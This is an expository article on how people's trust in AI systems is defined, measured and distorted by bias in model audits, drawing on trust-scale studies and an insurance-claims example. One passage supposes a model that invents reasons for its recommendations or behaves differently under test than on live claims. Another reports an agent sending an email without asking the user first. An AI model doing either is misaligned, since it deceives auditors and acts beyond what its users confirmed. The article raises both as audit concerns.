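# Measuring human trust in AI systems and the cognitive biases that distort it in model audits

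## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance in a model audit

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Researchers studied this attitude among pilots and factory operators long before they studied it among chatbot users. It also matters in a model audit, a structured examination of an AI model to decide whether an organisation may use it, and for what. Software can run many of the tests, but people usually interpret the results and reach the verdict. A cognitive bias, meaning a systematic departure of judgement from some stated standard, can therefore change the verdict even if the model stays the same.

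### An audit from sample to decision

Suppose an insurance company wants a language model to read incoming claims and recommend either paying at once or sending the file to a human adjuster. Before the company switches it on, three reviewers check 200 of its recommendations on old claims. They mark 188 right and 12 wrong, agree on an overall rating of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and write a short report. A manager who has never seen the outputs reads the report and decides whether to use the model.

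Human trust affects this process at four points. A reviewer has to decide how carefully to check each recommendation, and one who already thinks well of the model may open the underlying file less often and so leave errors out of the tally. The reviewers then have to turn the tally into a rating, and a count of 12 wrong out of 200 doesn't determine whether that rating should be a 3 or a 4. The manager forms her view of the model from a few paragraphs and a number, so it depends partly on how much she trusts the reviewers. If she approves the model, the adjusters who work with it decide on each claim whether to follow its recommendation.

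According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of companies that train the most computationally demanding models. From 1 January 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. These audits will check whether a developer complies with the law's safety requirements, not how often a model is right, but they also end with a human judgment of whether that compliance is "substantial".

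### What each term covers

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another. The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor or control them. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, quotes this definition but treats trust as an attitude that comes before the willingness. It draws on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour, such as acting on a system's output or letting the system decide.

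Separating trust from reliance is useful in practice because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also change what people do with a machine, and anyone who treats the behaviour as trust will mistake those influences for trust. Fields still use the word "trust" differently. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, provided that the person is vulnerable, uncertain and only partly in control. Two studies that define trust differently can therefore report opposite findings without contradicting each other.

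In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish actual trustworthiness (the objective characteristics that make a system worthy of trust) from perceived trustworthiness (the characteristics a person believes it has). They argue that engineers can build a safe and accurate system but cannot program trust into it, because people base their trust on limited and sometimes irrelevant cues.

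In the insurance case, actual trustworthiness includes how well the model would sort next year's claims, which nobody can observe yet. The 188 correct recommendations are imperfect evidence of this. Even if the 200 claims were a random sample of the claims to come, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. The rating of 4 reflects how trustworthy the reviewers perceive the model to be. Perceived trustworthiness and trust are hard to separate in practice, and Everett and colleagues note that many questionnaires mix items about the two. But people's ratings of an AI's ability do not perfectly match their ratings of trust, partly because some people are more trusting in general.

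Each of these can move while the others stay put:

- The vendor updates the model overnight, and the new version makes twice as many mistakes on water damage. Actual trustworthiness has fallen. Until someone notices, the rating, the manager's attitude and the adjusters' habits all stay the same.
- The reviewers rewrite their report and move the 12 errors from an appendix to the first page. The manager now thinks the model less capable. She may trust it as much as before if she is a person who trusts technology readily, and the adjusters, who never read the report, carry on as usual.
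- The manager hears about another insurer's disaster with an unrelated system. She still believes that this model is right about 94% of the time, but she no longer feels that it will serve her well. The company has signed a contract, so the use continues.
- A storm triples the number of claims. The adjusters start accepting recommendations without opening the files. Their reliance has risen, and their opinion of the model has not.

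The last two cases also appear in research. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint that found the reverse pattern. Participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. An auditor therefore cannot find out whether staff will over-rely on a model just by asking how much they trust it.

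Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

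They add two finer properties that matter for a rating scale, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the three reviewers would give a 4 both to a model that is right 94% of the time and to one that is right 80% of the time, their resolution is poor, even though one of those ratings may be fair. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or function of the system. The claims model might do very well on broken windscreens and badly on water damage, and a single overall rating would hide this from the manager. A single rating can also hide differences within trust itself, since confidence in a model's accuracy, comfort with using it and willingness to let it decide can vary separately.

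More trust is therefore not a sensible goal for an audit, and heavy use of a model does not prove that the audit succeeded. Irlenbusch states that nobody can infer calibration from use or delegation alone. Adjusters who follow every recommendation might be showing good sense or negligence, and we need evidence about the model to tell which.

### The objection that people can only rely on AI

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) starts with three conditions for trusting someone to do something. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do it, believes the other is competent, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. Ryan grants that these conditions can hold for AI. But trust between people also involves the possibility of betrayal and an expectation that the trusted person will act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation.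 An elevator that is out of order disappoints its passengers without betraying them. Ryan also borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they have no reason to trust him. AI has no feelings, so someone's dependence cannot move it to act, and it cannot bear responsibility for what it does. Ryan therefore considers a bare prediction that AI will perform well to be only a form of reliance.

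He also has a practical worry that calling a model trustworthy can draw attention away from the people who built and deployed it. This applies directly to audits. If the claims model holds up hundreds of valid payments, the insurer and the vendor have to answer for it.

Pritchard (2026) gives a more recent version of the objection in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, arguing that someone who is a trustworthy source of information must at least present what they believe to be true. A creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it gives her pupils accurate information, but a pupil who found out what she believed would feel betrayed. On Pritchard's account, generative AI does not understand its own output and so cannot believe or disbelieve it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. The argument depends heavily on the premise that generative AI lacks this understanding,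 which Pritchard acknowledges some researchers dispute.

Other philosophers deny that trustworthiness requires goodwill. The 2026 paper *Beyond the algorithm* summarises the position of Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They hold that an artefact acquires obligations from its function, which comes from its designers' intentions or from a history of successful performance. On this view, a claims model could be trustworthy in the full sense. A critic could reply that a function gives a machine a specification to meet, not an obligation.

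Researchers can measure trust without settling this dispute. Everett and colleagues distinguish whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as something to trust. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five. This is modest evidence, since people may say "trust" and mean only that they expect the thing to work. But Pritchard also grants that people often trust generative AI much as they would trust a person, despite thinking them mistaken. Even if they are mistaken, researchers can ask about their attitude and observe what changes it.

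Much of the disagreement is also about what "trust" means. Lee and See's definition includes uncertainty, vulnerability and an expectation of help, but doesn't require goodwill, so what they call trust is close to what Ryan would call reliance. However, Ryan's "reliance" covers both the expectation and the act of depending on the machine. Research on audits has to separate the expectation from the act, because the manager can lose confidence in the model while the adjusters keep following it.

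### When a judgement counts as biased

Saying that the manager trusts the model "too little" only expresses disagreement unless someone specifies the right amount. The main standard used below is that the same evidence should yield the same verdict. Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who expects competent people with the same evidence to converge when they judge how far they can rely on something. She doesn't expect the same of placing trust, because people give and withhold trust in ways that go beyond the evidence or fall short of it. An audit rating is meant to be a judgement of the evidence, so the standard applies more strictly to the rating than to the manager's private unease.

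This standard can be applied without knowing how accurate the model is. An experimenter can randomly assign reviewers to two groups and show both the same 200 recommendations, with the 12 errors near the beginning for one group and near the end for the other. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in experience and prior opinion, so if one group rates the model clearly lower, the order has changed the ratings. The difference also has to be systematic to count as bias. Three reviewers whose ratings scatter around the same average with no pattern are inconsistent, which is a problem for the rating as a measure, but they are not biased in any particular direction.

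Consistency alone is a weak standard because a reviewer who gives every model a 4 meets it perfectly. Where someone knows the right answers, auditors also need to check ratings against the model's measured accuracy. Even a rating that passes this check may have been a lucky guess. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) bases the justification for believing that a system is trustworthy on the quality of the process that produced the belief. In an audit, that process is the procedure the reviewers followed.

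People can also see the same evidence and reasonably make different decisions. A manager whose company would go bankrupt after one bad month has reason to be stricter than a competitor with large reserves. Irlenbusch notes that resistance to AI may express a principle about agency or dignity rather than an irrational aversion. A manager may fully accept the 94% figure and still think that a person should handle every claim after a death in the family.

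Observers most easily mistake a reviewer's reaction for bias when she reacts strongly to a single error. Suppose that needlessly sending a small, valid claim to an adjuster costs the insurer $20 in staff time, while paying a large fraudulent claim at once costs $50,000. One model makes 12 mistakes in 200 claims, each costing $20, for a total of $240. Another makes only seven, but one of them is paying a fraudulent claim, and the total is $50,120. A reviewer may prefer the first model, at 94% correct, to the second, at 96.5%, because its mistakes cost far less in total. She should be cautious about that preference, because one expensive error in 200 is little evidence of how often such errors occur. It would be sensible to test both models on more large claims.

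An error can also show that a model's correct answers were lucky. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He argues that a skydiver should not trust it, because each success could so easily have been a failure. Likewise, a reviewer might trace one wrong payment to the model reading the amount from the wrong box on the form, and realise that its other payments were right only because the two boxes usually match. She would then have good grounds to mark the model down by far more than one error in 200, but not to mark it down further because she met that claim on the first morning instead of the last afternoon.

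## Deciding what to measure

The three insurance reviewers each gave their claims model a 4 out of 5, but they hadn't agreed on what the number measured. One may have meant that the model is usually right, another that she would feel fine working with it, and the third that he would let it pay claims unsupervised. The first is an estimate, the second a feeling and the third an intention. A bias could shift one without affecting the others, so an auditor has to decide which to ask about before writing the question.

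### Confidence in accuracy

Confidence in accuracy is a person's estimate of how often the system is right on a stated kind of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked participants, "How likely do you think AI is to answer correctly on the next trial?", on a scale from 0 to 100. This wording is useful because anyone who knows the system's accuracy can check the answer. Someone who keeps answering 90 about a system that is right 60% of the time overestimates its accuracy by 30 points.

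Other wordings lack this advantage. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked "How confident are you in the AI device?" and offered seven answers, from strongly unconfident to strongly confident. A 6 on that scale doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so nobody can say whether it is too high.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured "trust towards AI prediction accuracy" with three statements: "I trust the AI's predictions", "I am comfortable adopting the AI's predictions" and "I believe the AI uses appropriate methods to reach predictions". None of these measures how often participants think the AI is right, which makes one of the study's results hard to interpret. In the second experiment, 126 people worked with an AI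 that guessed which American city a photo showed and displayed a confidence figure with each guess. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and participants saw its overall accuracy after ten practice photos. The researchers had told each group whether the AI's confidence figures were too high, too low or about right. People who knew the figures were too high or too low rated their trust in the AI's prediction accuracy at about 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the rest.

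Li and colleagues found this drop concerning because the AI's accuracy had not changed. But the participants may have known that the AI was right 70% of the time, and only felt less comfortable adopting its guesses or thought less of its methods. Asking them what percentage of its guesses were right would have shown whether they underestimated its accuracy.

A person who gives a high estimate expects the next output of that kind to be right, but she may not be able to tell which outputs are wrong or be willing to rely on them when much is at stake. Freel and colleagues argue that someone with little to lose may be confident in an AI and still not trust it with a critical decision.

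### Comfort with use

Comfort with use is how at ease a person feels about using the system, or having it used on them. The second statement in Li and colleagues' scale is a typical wording. If a question leaves out the setting, each person has to imagine one. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, included the setting in their statements. Twenty computer science undergraduates did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send email, and then rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. They tended to agree that they were comfortable with it only in a sandbox or other low-risk setting (4.00 on average), and that they would hesitate to use it with their real accounts (3.85). They agreed more strongly that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45).

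A question about comfort should also specify whom or what the person is rating. Adjusters asked about "the claims system" might think of the model alone, or of the model and the colleague who reviews its output. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports separate comfort ratings for a human adviser, an AI assistant and the two together. Ratings of the adviser varied more when the advice contained errors (a standard deviation of 1.64, compared with 0.97 when it didn't), while ratings of the AI varied about equally either way.

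People affected by an AI system can feel differently about it from the people who use it. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations as things stood, and for 58% if AI became cheaper and better than a human. According to Harvard's summary, people rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists even when the survey described the AI as better, faster and cheaper. Friis and Riley asked about acceptance, which isn't quite the same as comfort, but the result suggests that people can be uncomfortable with a system without having a low opinion of its ability.

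High comfort with an AI system is also a poor guide to its ability. People can be at ease with a system because it resembles one they already use, or because nothing has gone wrong yet. Auditors can't check comfort against a correct value the way they can check a person's estimate of the system's accuracy.

### Willingness to delegate

Willingness to delegate is a person's readiness to let the system make a decision instead of making it themselves. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, people playing the part of imagery analysts rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the same decision to AI in future. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players of a game said how confident an AI adviser would have to be before they relied on its output. They could choose a threshold,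 such as "at least 70%" or "at least 90%", or answer that they would always evaluate its decision themselves. This question measures how good a person needs the system to be, separately from how good they think it is.

Delegating a decision to an AI is different from accepting its recommendation after reading it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) counted the two separately among 23 expert players of a question-answering game. The players made 387 decisions about whether to let an AI act without knowing its output, and 1,440 about what to do with a suggestion they could see. An insurance adjuster who reads the model's recommendation, opens the file and agrees has adopted its advice, and would be delegating only if the payment went out without her review.

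The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study cared about this difference. In one task, OpenClaw drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing them first. They rated their trust in the agent on that task at 3.10 out of 5, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting at 4.65. When it only identified which file to submit for an assignment, the ratings were 3.80 and 2.40. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One had told the agent to send the email, but still thought there should be "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". However, the students also rated the email task the least successful of the five, at 3.70 compared with 4.80 for the file check, so part of their reluctance may have been about quality.

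A high score for willingness means the person would let the system decide under the conditions she has in mind. She may be willing because she thinks the system is excellent, is busy, or is unsure of her own judgement.

### Why a confident person may refuse to delegate

Suppose the claims model is right on 85% of the claims in some category and an experienced adjuster is right on 80%. She knows both figures and believes them. Her mistakes cost the company $100 each on average, because she speaks to the customer afterwards and often catches them in time. The model's mistakes cost $200 each, because nobody speaks to the customer afterwards.

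Over 100 claims, the model would make 15 mistakes, costing $3,000, and the adjuster would make 20, costing $2,000. If one of her mistakes counts as 1 unit of loss, the expected loss per claim is:

- Model: 0.15 × 2 = 0.30
- Adjuster: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

She can be entirely confident that the model is right more often than she is, and rightly refuse to let it decide.

In general, delegating has the lower expected loss when

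(1 − *a*) × *C* < (1 − *h*) × *c*

where *a* and *h* are the accuracy of the AI and the human, and *C* and *c* are the costs of their errors. With the adjuster at 80% and the model's errors costing twice as much, the model would have to be right more than 90% of the time.

This leaves out the adjuster's time. If her work on each claim costs the company more than $10, the $1,000 advantage disappears and delegation becomes cheaper. Similarly, it can be sensible to delegate tedious work to a system less accurate than oneself if its errors cost little. We can't tell whether a reviewer's unwillingness to delegate is a bias without knowing what errors and labour cost, so a question about delegation should state both.

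### From beliefs about accuracy to delegation

Biswas and colleagues measured how people's estimates of an AI's accuracy change and how those estimates relate to decisions to delegate. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave each three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The tasks were finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks. Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants either answered or let the AI answer, saw the correct solution, and then estimated the AI's accuracy again and rated their confidence in their own ability.

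Participants' estimates carried over from task to task. When they rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next about 3 points higher (about 4 in a simpler analysis). Some of this could come from people who are generous in all their ratings. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' final estimate for that previous task. Since the order was random, this suggests that experience on one task affected expectations for the next.

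Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a person who has watched an assistant fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its other abilities. But carry-over misled people in this experiment, and it could do the same in an audit. A reviewer who spent the morning reading the claims model's excellent letters to customers may start on water damage with an estimate of the model's ability that is partly based on those letters.

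Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The researchers worked out how firmly each person held her initial belief by asking what she would think after one more right answer and after one more wrong one. For example, someone might start at 60%, as firmly as if she had already seen six right answers out of ten. Another right answer makes it seven out of eleven, so she should move to about 64%, but the typical participant would have moved to about 62%. After a short test, a reviewer's estimate may therefore still reflect her earlier expectations more than it should.

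Both kinds of confidence predicted whether people delegated. In a regression that included both, each measured from 0 to 1, the coefficient was +1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence. For someone with an even chance of letting the AI answer, a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy corresponds to a chance of about 55%, and 10 points more self-confidence corresponds to about 46%. If both are 10 points higher, the differences nearly cancel out. These are associations, because the researchers didn't assign people their beliefs, but they fit the adjuster's calculation, which also compares the AI with the human. Asking reviewers only about the AI covers half of that comparison, so an auditor should also ask them how often they think they would be right themselves.

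### High trust with checking

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, 2026) studied how a general trust rating relates to willingness to delegate. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then inspected an answer presented as an AI's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate fully. The table shows how many of the 392 trials fell into each combination of trust rating and choice.

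| Trust rating | Would reject the AI's help | Would use it and check | Would delegate fully | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 122 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 153 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 64 |

Trust strongly predicted the choice. When participants rated their trust one point above their own average, the odds that they chose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and the plausible range runs from 7 to 31. Because the analysis compares people with themselves, the result doesn't merely reflect that some people are keener on AI than others. But participants rated their trust immediately before choosing, and they may have wanted the two to match.

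Yet participants who reported high trust seldom handed the task over completely. They gave a 3 or 4 in 217 trials, and in 172 of those (79%) they still rejected the AI's help or chose to check its output. Even at the highest rating, they chose to check in 37 of 64 trials, so an auditor who took a 4 as permission to remove the human check would have been wrong in most of those trials. Participants fully delegated the task at a rating of 2 or below in only three trials.

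Chiatti and colleagues also found that the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive video, or roughly threefold over the session, while trust showed no such trend. This finding was exploratory, and the rise may reflect learning, growing used to the AI or fatigue. The choices were also hypothetical, so the study measured stated willingness to delegate rather than behaviour.

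### What the three measures leave out

A reviewer could rate the claims model highly on all three measures and still think it dishonest. For example, if the model sends a claim to an adjuster and explains that the receipts are inconsistent, the reviewer may agree that the claim needed a second look but suspect that the model made up the reason.

Everett and colleagues separate performance trust, which concerns a system's ability and reliability, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust in this sense only requires that people judge machines in moral terms, which they do. For example, they note that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral, even though such weapons could be more efficient than soldiers. They also cite a preprint covering 20 AI systems, in which judgements of performance predicted overall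 trust better for some systems, such as Google Maps, and judgements of morality predicted it better for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

Many questionnaires combine both kinds of trust in one score. A widely used scale for trust in automation includes "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Freel and colleagues' trust questionnaire has 12 statements about risk, benevolence, competence and dependence, including one that the AI "is interested in understanding my needs and preferences". The AI in their study was an image classifier. A participant who sensibly thought it had no interest in her needs would have lowered her trust score even if she doubted none of its classifications.

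An audit should ask about sincerity separately because it affects how far the test results apply. The tally of 188 correct recommendations is useful evidence about next year only if the model treats live claims as it treated the test claims. A reviewer who suspects that it behaves differently under test should be less confident in its future accuracy than the tally alone would justify. She may also want to discount the model's explanations for its recommendations, which the adjusters will read every day.

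Existing scales also include questions about whether people understand how the system works and whether they consider its developers trustworthy. Both are better treated as possible reasons for trust than as parts of it. An auditor might record them to find out why two reviewers with the same evidence disagree.

### Three scores or one

A single number is convenient for a manager comparing five vendors, and averaging several questions about the same thing evens out careless answers. But confidence, comfort and willingness are not the same thing. Imagine three reviewers who score a model from 0 to 100 on each of them, in that order:

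- The first gives 90, 80 and 40. She thinks the model is accurate and wants to keep the decision, perhaps because its errors are expensive.
- The second gives 70, 70 and 70.
- The third gives 50, 70 and 90. He believes that the model is wrong half the time and would let it decide anyway.

All three average 70, so the average gives the manager no reason to speak to the third reviewer, though she ought to do so before she approves anything.

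An average also depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to each option. Chiatti and colleagues' three options have an order but no natural distances between them. If rejection counts as 0, verification as 50 and full delegation as 100, the mean over their 392 trials is 42. If verification counts as 25, on the view that a person who checks everything has delegated very little, the mean is 27.

Averaging can also disguise a bias. If reviewers who see the errors last feel 15 points less comfortable but give the same estimate of accuracy and are just as willing to delegate, the average of the three scores falls by 5 points. The order would then seem to have slightly lowered overall trust, when it had clearly lowered only comfort.

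An auditor should therefore report the three scores separately, with estimated accuracy next to measured accuracy and the delegation question next to the costs it assumed. If company policy requires a single rating, the company should set the weights before the reviewers begin and print the separate scores beside it. For the claims model, the manager might then read that it sorted 94% of the test claims correctly, that the reviewers expect it to sort between 85% and 95% of new claims correctly, and that two of the three reviewers would still want an adjuster to check every water damage claim.

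## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Two reviewers of the claims model score 4.2 and 4.8 on a seven-point trust questionnaire. They may disagree about the model, or the questionnaire may be too imprecise to distinguish them. Whether it is precise enough depends on its reliability, meaning how consistently it measures. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure, and a questionnaire can be reliable without being valid. For example, if it actually measured enthusiasm for gadgets, each reviewer could get a steady score, but the manager would learn little about their trust in the claims model.

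Reliability and validity both matter for research on bias, because an unreliable questionnaire can hide a small shift in trust and an invalid one can measure a shift in something else.

### The most widely used scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a scale for trust in automated systems in 2000, and researchers now use it for AI more than any other trust scale. People rate its 12 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". Many researchers reverse the negative answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one trust score. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two were almost perfectly opposed in their data (a correlation of about −0.95).

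Two recent studies tested the scale on AI and gave conflicting advice. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) began with two experiments, each with 270 Americans. Participants read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing phone plans, that had behaved either well or badly. The researchers concluded that the scale is a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI.

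Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers concluded that the scale measures trust and distrust separately, and strongly advised against combining them in one score.

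### Internal consistency and the margin of error

Both studies assessed reliability through internal consistency, which is how far people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

α = [*k* / (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)]

Variance measures how widely people's answers spread. If the answers to different items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. If each person gave one answer to all 12 items, the total would have 144 times the variance of a single item, while the item variances would add up to only 12 times that amount, and alpha would be 1. When the items have similar variances, alpha depends only on their number and the average correlation between them, *r*:

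α = *k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94, which for 12 items corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57.

Alpha also gives a rough margin of error for one person's score. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − α). Scores for the self-driving car in McGrath and colleagues' first experiment had a standard deviation of 1.27, so the standard error is 1.27 × √0.06, or about 0.31. Two standard errors are roughly 0.6 points, so a reviewer who scores 4.2 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 3.6 to 4.8. Because both scores contain error when two reviewers are compared, they would have to differ by about 0.9 points before the gap clearly exceeded that error, so the reviewers with 4.2 and 4.8 may not disagree.

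An experiment with hundreds of participants can still detect a shift of a few tenths of a point, because the errors largely cancel out in the averages. In an audit with three reviewers, the errors may not cancel out.

The figure of 0.94 is also somewhat inflated, because McGrath and colleagues calculated it by pooling people who had read about good systems with people who had read about bad ones. Trust scores averaged 2.95 (standard deviation 0.79) among those who read about the bad car and 4.55 (standard deviation 1.17) among those who read about the good car. Pooling the two groups raises the standard deviation to 1.27, and about 40% of the pooled variance comes from which car people read about.

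Pooling raises alpha because reliability is the share of the variance in scores that isn't error. If the standard error is 0.31 in both groups, the error variance is about 0.097, and reliability works out as follows:

- Both groups together: 1 − 0.097 / 1.27² = 0.94
- Good car only: 1 − 0.097 / 1.17² = 0.93
- Bad car only: 1 − 0.097 / 0.79² = 0.84

Reviewers in an audit all look at the same model. A questionnaire that easily separates people who saw a good system from people who saw a terrible one may be much worse at detecting differences in trust between these reviewers.

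### Why a high alpha does not prove one dimension

A high alpha doesn't prove that all the items measure one thing, though people often read it that way. Suppose a scale has 12 items in two blocks of six, and items correlate at 0.8 within a block but not at all between blocks, so the blocks measure two unrelated things. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.36, and alpha is 0.87, which most researchers would call good. If items in different blocks correlate at 0.4, alpha rises to 0.94, the same value McGrath and colleagues found, although the scale still has two distinct parts.

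Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a scale measures. They look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations among the items. In a confirmatory analysis, they propose a structure first and then check how well it fits the data. Common rules of thumb for a good fit are a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA, which measures misfit, below 0.06.

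A scale can have high alpha without measuring a single dimension, as *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) shows. Its 16-item scale for laypeople's trust in medical AI has two items for each of eight factors. In a test on 300 people, alpha for the whole scale was 0.95, but a one-factor model fitted badly (CFI 0.84, RMSEA 0.14), while the eight-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.99, RMSEA 0.05).

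Some researchers prefer another coefficient, omega, because alpha assumes that every item reflects the underlying factor equally strongly. Omega uses each item's loading, which is the strength of its link to the factor:

ω = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances]

A high omega doesn't show that a scale measures a single dimension either. Larasati and colleagues' one-factor model didn't fit the data, but its omega would still be high. The average loading was 0.74, which leaves an error variance of about 0.46 per item and gives an omega of about 0.95 for 16 items.

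Factor analysis of the Jian scale favours two factors. Scharowski and colleagues found that a single factor fitted poorly (CFI 0.89, RMSEA 0.16). Separate factors for the positive and negative items fitted better (CFI 0.95, RMSEA 0.10), though the RMSEA was still too high by the usual standard. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in each of their first two experiments. The item about being wary loaded on both factors in the first experiment, but in the second it fitted better with the other negative items.

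The studies therefore differ mainly in how they treat the two factors. McGrath and colleagues kept the single score, partly because they took the scale's high internal consistency as a sign that its items measure a similar construct. This is a weak argument, since two distinct factors can produce internal consistency just as high. Their better argument is that both factors may belong to one broader kind of trust. If so, a total score would be reasonable for some purposes, much as a school reports an overall mark alongside marks for each subject.

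### Distrust, or just negative wording?

Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust. Measurement error alone would not explain why this is so far from −1, because perfect opposites should still have correlated at about −0.91, given the alphas of the two parts (0.94 and 0.88). Trust also correlated more strongly with positive feelings (0.41) than distrust did (−0.17).

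But all the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive, so the second factor may reflect how people respond to negative wording. Both research teams acknowledge this. Some people misread negative items, and others tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement. That habit would weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust, and could also produce the uneven correlations with mood. To separate content from wording, researchers could add items such as "The system is not dependable" and see whether the answers group with trust or with distrust.

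Reversing the negative items doesn't solve this problem. Someone who carelessly answers 6 to everything gets 6 on the seven positive items and, after reversal, 2 on the five negative ones. The average is 4.3, which looks like a moderate opinion. A careful reviewer who trusts the claims model on windscreens but distrusts it on water damage might give the same answers. If the auditor reports trust and distrust separately, both people score 6 on each, which at least gives the auditor a reason to talk to them.

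Scharowski and colleagues similarly argue that people in the middle of a single scale may have mixed evidence or none. Separate trust and distrust scores can distinguish someone with strong reasons for both from a newcomer who is low on both. Researchers still often combine them. For example, *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* reports reversing three cautiously worded items of another trust questionnaire and adding them to the total, with an alpha of 0.87. Separate scores require no extra data collection, and an auditor can report them without deciding whether distrust is a distinct attitude.

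Even positive statements can mean different things to different people. Larasati and colleagues asked nine laypeople to explain draft items in their own words. They interpreted the statement that the AI "uses appropriate methods" as referring to methods that are ethical, that get the job done, that a human professional would use, or even that take data without permission. Li and colleagues used almost the same phrase in their three-item measure of trust in prediction accuracy. Another draft item was about whether the system suited the person's "style", which made one participant think of yoga apps. Larasati and colleagues changed some of the wording, but one of their final items still combines understanding the system with feeling confident about using it in future, so someone who understands it but finds it hard to use can't answer accurately.

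Even small edits to a questionnaire can affect responses, because people react differently to different names for the same technology. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "the system" with "the AI" throughout the Jian scale, and they cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter validated trust questionnaires. An auditor who rewrites the items can't assume that the published reliability figures still apply.

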